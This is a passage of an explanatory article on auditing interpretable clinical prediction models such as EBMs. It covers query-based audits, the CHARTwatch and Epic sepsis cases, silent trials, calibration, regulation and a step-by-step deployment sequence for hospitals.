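If queries can find large faults in any model, the main advantage of an EBM is that the auditor knows when the list of effects is complete. If a model with ten yes/no inputs is a GAM without interactions, 11 queries reveal everything it computes: one for a patient with none of the conditions, and one for each condition alone. If the model can combine the inputs in any way, the auditor has to query all 1,024 combinations. With 25 inputs, there are more than 33 million. An auditor using a language model or script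 has to choose which ones to try, and will miss any effect confined to the others. An EBM can't contain an unusual effect of three conditions together, because it has no terms that combine three inputs.

The graphs can also come with histograms, which can reveal problems that a prediction doesn't, such as the missing normal heart rates in the pneumonia data or the changed clotting test in Münster. A model queried about a heart rate of 75 returns a risk with no sign that normal heart rates were missing from its data.

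An EBM is also easier to repair, because a developer can change its asthma score without changing its other terms. When Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to raise their neural network's log-odds for women farmers by exactly 1.6 and leave all other patients unchanged, it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds in all three runs, because this minimized the largest error. When given a stated tolerance and code, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but changed other patients' by 0.2 on average, nearly the size of the asthma effect.

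An auditor reading a model may overlook one of the terms involved in an effect, such as the disease count in the case of asthma. An auditor who instead queries the model with the same patient with and without asthma, changing the disease count to match, gets the whole effect by subtracting one output from the other. Anyone who can read an EBM can also query it, so an auditor can use the graphs to choose which inputs to test and the queries to measure how they change a patient's risk.

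## What must be checked besides the graphs before clinical use?

Graphs and queries show an auditor what a predictor computes. A hospital also needs to know whether the predictions are accurate for its own patients, and whether those patients do better when staff act on the predictions.

### Has inspection come before real use?

A short search found no published account of an EBM in routine use at a hospital. Some may be in use, since hospitals don't have to publish such accounts, but most published EBMs stop at an earlier stage. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery*, by Sail, presents an EBM that predicts heart damage around the time of an operation, with an AUC of 0.730. On the records of later patients, it would have avoided 18.2% of troponin tests, which detect such damage. Sail says it still needs prospective and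 external validation before clinical use. The Münster clinicians who reviewed their readmission model graph by graph also tested the resulting model only on past records.

Other readable models have got no closer to clinical use. Leiden University Medical Center built one that sorts intensive care patients into five groups by their risk of readmission. Patients in one group, whose white blood cell count rose clearly in the day before discharge, were readmitted more than three times as often as average. The Dutch news site Skipr reports that doctors do not use the model in practice. The developers of MySurgeryRisk, a system that predicts complications after surgery, tried both GAMs and random forests. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Artificial Intelligence System Predicts Postoperative Complications*, the random forests did better overall.

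The nearest documented case is CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto launched on its general medicine ward in autumn 2020. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software estimates, every hour, each patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care. The first part of the model is a set of regression splines, which build curves from joined straight lines and can multiply them to represent interactions. A logistic regression then combines the resulting score with the patient's earlier scores. People could read such a model, although they would have to follow a patient's scores over time to understand a prediction. Clinicians helped design the system and met the developers every week, but the paper describes no session in which anyone reviewed the learned curves.

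*Supporting long-term condition management* (Burns, Cushing and colleagues, 2024) sets out a Glasgow team's nine-stage procedure, which formally includes inspecting the model. The team built two predictors for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), one for death within 12 months and one for readmission within 90 days. Before approving a model, clinicians judge whether explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions are biologically plausible. The data scientists can then rework or remove a suspect input. Next they write an approval report, which the clinicians discuss at a structured meeting. Live use takes place within a registered clinical investigation.

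This order is sensible, but the candidate models included random forests and boosted trees. For such models, clinicians see a SHAP summary, not the model itself. So neither Toronto nor Glasgow provides a test of whether reading a glass-box model's curves makes the model safer in use.

### Which check can find which fault?

| What could be wrong | Check that can reveal it | What the check can miss |
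|---|---|---|
| Risks too high or too low, overall or in one group | Calibration and subgroup results on recent patients | Harm from acting on the predictions |
| Patterns peculiar to one hospital | Validation at another hospital | Habits that both hospitals share |
| Live data that differ from the research data | Silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody acts on it | How staff respond to the output |
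| Decisions that leave patients worse off | Trial of effects on care | Rare harms, and changes after the trial |
| Changes after launch | Monitoring | Faults present from the start |

The asthma pattern could pass the first three checks, because asthmatic patients would still receive intensive care during a silent trial, and probably at a second hospital too. Testing the model's effects in a trial that sent these patients home would be unethical. The main protection against this fault is an auditor who asks about treatment while reading the graphs.

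### Calibration at the cut-off that matters

CHARTwatch shows why a hospital should look beyond the AUC. Clinicians had said they could accept two false alerts for each correct one. The developers chose a cut-off at which they expected 40% of alerted patients to die or be transferred to intensive care, a step-up unit or palliative care. That is 1.5 false alerts for each correct one.

| | Silent period | After launch |
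|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.768 |
| Alerted patients with a bad outcome | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| False alerts per correct one | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The AUC rose while the alerts became less reliable. Part of the shortfall from 40% may have arisen because the developers excluded very short and very long stays when setting the cut-off but included them later. The ward received more false alerts than its clinicians had wanted, and a reader could not have predicted this from the curves.

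Pou-Prom and colleagues report no calibration curve and no results by age or sex. Subgroup results matter because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk of death for men and 8% for women, when 10% of each group die. With equal numbers of men and women, its average prediction is correct. But a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 9% would send home the women and keep the men, although their actual risk is the same.

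Burns and colleagues point out that a model can perform similarly in two groups at one cut-off and very differently at another. The hospital should therefore compare groups at the cut-off it intends to use, with enough patients in each group. If 20 of 200 patients in a group die, the true risk could be from about 7% to 15%, so the comparison could easily miss an error of three percentage points.

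### A sepsis model that failed at another hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model, used by hundreds of American hospitals, did much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. The developer had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12 of every 100 patients it flagged had sepsis.

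Graphs could not have shown these failures, because all the numbers depend on what happened to patients in Michigan. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can read in principle, but its developer had kept the details private. Even a full set of coefficients would not have shown how well they suited another hospital's patients and records.

*Development and validation of a machine learning model integrated with the clinical workflow* (Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes a boosted-tree sepsis model for the five hospitals of Virtua Health in New Jersey. Its inputs include counts of antibiotics such as vancomycin. Doctors who order vancomycin often suspect a serious infection already, so an alert based on the order may come too late to help them. A curve in which more antibiotics meant a higher risk of sepsis would still look medically sound. An auditor who saw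 one could ask for a test that uses only predictions made before treatment began, because the graph alone would not show how accurate those predictions are.

Virtua had been using a commercial sepsis model that raised false alarms for 30% of patients without sepsis. Mahyoub and colleagues report 6% for their own model after launch. In their training data, about 9% of patients had sepsis. At that rate, the commercial model would raise about 274 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and the new one about 55.

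The comparison depends on the cut-offs, because any model raises fewer false alarms if a hospital sets its cut-off higher. The new model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it detected, was 92% before launch and 91% afterwards. These figures are not quite comparable either, because the researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes in the first test and from billing categories in the second.

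### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but staff don't see its predictions and care for patients as before. The predictions can't affect outcomes, so the hospital can still interpret calibration in the usual way.

St. Michael's began its silent trial in November 2019. The developers had planned four months but added six because of the COVID-19 pandemic. During the trial, the hospital replaced its troponin test with a more sensitive one, so the developers had to rescale the results for the model. This resembles the changed clotting test in Münster, but the St. Michael's team could correct the data before launch. They also found that the connections to the databases for drugs and nurses' notes were unreliable, so they removed both sources. They report that the model performed no worse without them.

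The developers were still changing the software during the silent trial, so it was not a wholly independent test of the finished system. Pou-Prom and colleagues also write that the silent trial did not overlap with the test data, but elsewhere they describe the test data as coming from the silent period.

An auditor should also read the code that prepares the inputs. The training records for CHARTwatch contained a body temperature of 6,932°C and a breathing rate of 20,147. To handle such errors, the developers trimmed each input at its 1st and 99th percentiles, which for breathing were 15 and 28 breaths a minute. If they moved values outside this range to the nearest limit, as seems likely, the model can't distinguish a patient taking 28 breaths a minute from one taking 45. In the pneumonia model, risk climbs steeply between those rates. A graph of the trimmed input could look reasonable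 without showing that the software had discarded the most alarming values.

Other hospitals have similarly kept predictions from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which covered 1,052 admissions, with results calculated for each month. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes software at Amsterdam UMC that calculates a risk each morning for every cardiology outpatient due that day and stores it with the five most influential inputs, for research only.

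*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes software that saves the patient data behind each live prediction, so that researchers can later run another model on the same data. A developer could use this to see which patients would have received different predictions from an edited model than from the original.

There is no agreed length for a silent trial, and Pou-Prom and colleagues call for research on the question. The number of patients needed sets a minimum length. To estimate a death rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 860 patients, and the same number in each subgroup it wants to judge separately. The trial should also last long enough to include any planned change in tests or record systems.

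### Do patients do better?

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after the tool's launch. This is the best outcome result for any of the partly readable models discussed here, but it comes from the organisation that built the system, and the study was not randomised. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the researchers compared 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the launch, and used 8,470 admissions to wards without alerts to account for changes over time. The pandemic began some months before the launch and changed the general medicine ward more than most, because that ward took in most of the COVID-19 patients who did not need intensive care, so the other wards may be an imperfect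 comparison.

The result also reflects a whole programme of care. Doctors received alerts, charge nurses tried to give high-risk patients more experienced nurses, and the palliative care team received a daily list. If the study counted deaths under palliative care as anticipated, earlier referrals could have reduced the number of unanticipated deaths without anyone living longer. The total number of deaths would help show whether this happened.

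A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one that assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without an early warning system based on nurses' records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Randomising whole units makes sense because nurses who receive alerts about some patients may change how they care for the others. The trial did not test a GAM, and according to the same summary, warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results. A hospital therefore can't assume from this trial that its own predictor will help.

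Early warning is also a safer use than deciding whom to send home, because the main response to an alert is more care. But the asthma problem can still occur. If experienced nurses are assigned to patients with high scores, patients whose scores are too low may get less experienced nurses.

### Monitoring a model that changes its own data

After launch, a model's alerts can change the outcomes used to judge its predictions. An alert may lead doctors to prevent a transfer to intensive care, which makes a correct prediction look false. It may also prompt a transfer that would not otherwise have happened, which makes the prediction look right. At St. Michael's, the share of alerted patients who died or went to intensive care rose from 17.2% to 25.7%. These figures can't show whether the predictions improved or staff responded to the alerts.

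Alerts can also change the inputs. CHARTwatch's inputs include whether each measurement was taken in the last six hours and how long ago the previous one was taken. After an alert, the hospital's protocol calls for vital signs to be measured every four hours, so the model's next prediction for that patient depends partly on how nurses responded to the last one. If the developers refitted the model on these records, it could learn from the effects of its own alerts. Pou-Prom and colleagues recognise the wider problem of refitting after care has changed but have not solved it.

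Some measures are easier to interpret. If the share of missing values or the average of a blood test changes suddenly, the cause is usually a change in the records rather than an effect of the alerts, provided that the protocol doesn't affect that input. Staff can also track how often they follow the protocol. At St. Michael's, they followed it for 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. This measure was lenient because it required only four sets of vital signs in 24 hours, while taking them every four hours would produce six.

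### What do the rules require?

Rules and guidelines focus much more on informing users than on inspecting what a model has learned. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. These include representative data, independent test sets, clear information for users and monitoring, but none specifically recommends reviewing the relationships a model has learned.

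The CHARTwatch team judged that they had followed all ten principles. To meet the one on clear information, they send an alert that names the patient, states that the risk is high and links to the care protocol. This is practical on a busy ward, but it gives doctors no information about the model's curves. A hospital can inform its users this way without anyone having inspected the model.

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, and the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software explains how the agency interprets this condition. A readable model could help meet it. But a doctor who reviews the recommendation for one patient may never see a term that understates other patients' risk, so this review does not replace an audit of the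 model.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand those limits, notice anomalies and override the system. Neither article specifically requires clinicians to read every learned relationship, although doing so would prepare them to notice anomalies. When these duties apply depends on how the law classifies the product, so a developer has to check the current official text.

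TRIPOD+AI lists what authors should report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge a study's risk of bias and whether it applies to their own patients. A study can do well on both even if no clinician has looked at the model's shape functions.

### An order of work for one model

The table lists a possible sequence of steps for a hospital that wants to use an EBM. In the last column, "evidence" means that real cases or experiments support the step, and "judgement" means that the step is based on reasoning.

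| Step | Who does it | What they need | What stops deployment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision | Senior clinician and statistician | List of care that a low score could remove | Nobody can say what low-risk patients would lose | Judgement |
| 2. Check the data | Data manager and developer | Recording times, units, codes for missing values, preparation code | An input is unavailable when the decision is made | Evidence |
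| 3. Inspect the graphs | Several clinicians separately, then together with the data manager | Expected shapes written beforehand, patient counts, a few planted faults | A dangerous term that nobody can explain or repair | Evidence that reviews find faults; judgement on how to run them |
| 4. Query and refit | Developer | Whole-patient comparisons, fresh samples, models without related inputs | A decision depends on an unstable shape | Evidence |
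| 5. Repair and retest | Developer, with a clinician's approval | Original model, reason for each edit, evidence suited to the fault | Plausible edits lead to different decisions | Mostly judgement |
| 6. Validate | Statistician outside the development team | Recent local patients and another hospital's, with subgroup results | Errors large enough to change decisions | Evidence |
| 7. Run silently | IT staff, developer and ward clinicians | Saved inputs, predictions and outcomes | Live inputs differ from those in the research data | Evidence |
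| 8. Test effects on care | Independent trial team | Randomised units where possible, deaths and other harms | More harm than under usual care | Evidence |
| 9. Monitor | Named clinician and data manager | Inputs, alerts, outcomes, record of edits | An input changes its meaning, or harm appears | Evidence that changes occur; judgement on limits |

The order of the steps is a judgement call. Inspection comes before validation because a reviewer who has already seen an excellent AUC may be more willing to excuse a strange curve. The hospital should also set its limits for steps 6 to 9 before seeing any results, and someone who did not build the model should have the power to stop deployment.

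If a finding at any step leads the team to change the model, they should return to step 3, because refitting can move a fault from one graph to another. A new laboratory test may need only a corrected conversion and a shorter silent trial.

Step 8 will be impossible for some uses, such as sending home asthmatic patients with pneumonia. The hospital could still use the predictor to identify patients who need extra attention and leave discharge decisions to doctors who have not seen the score.
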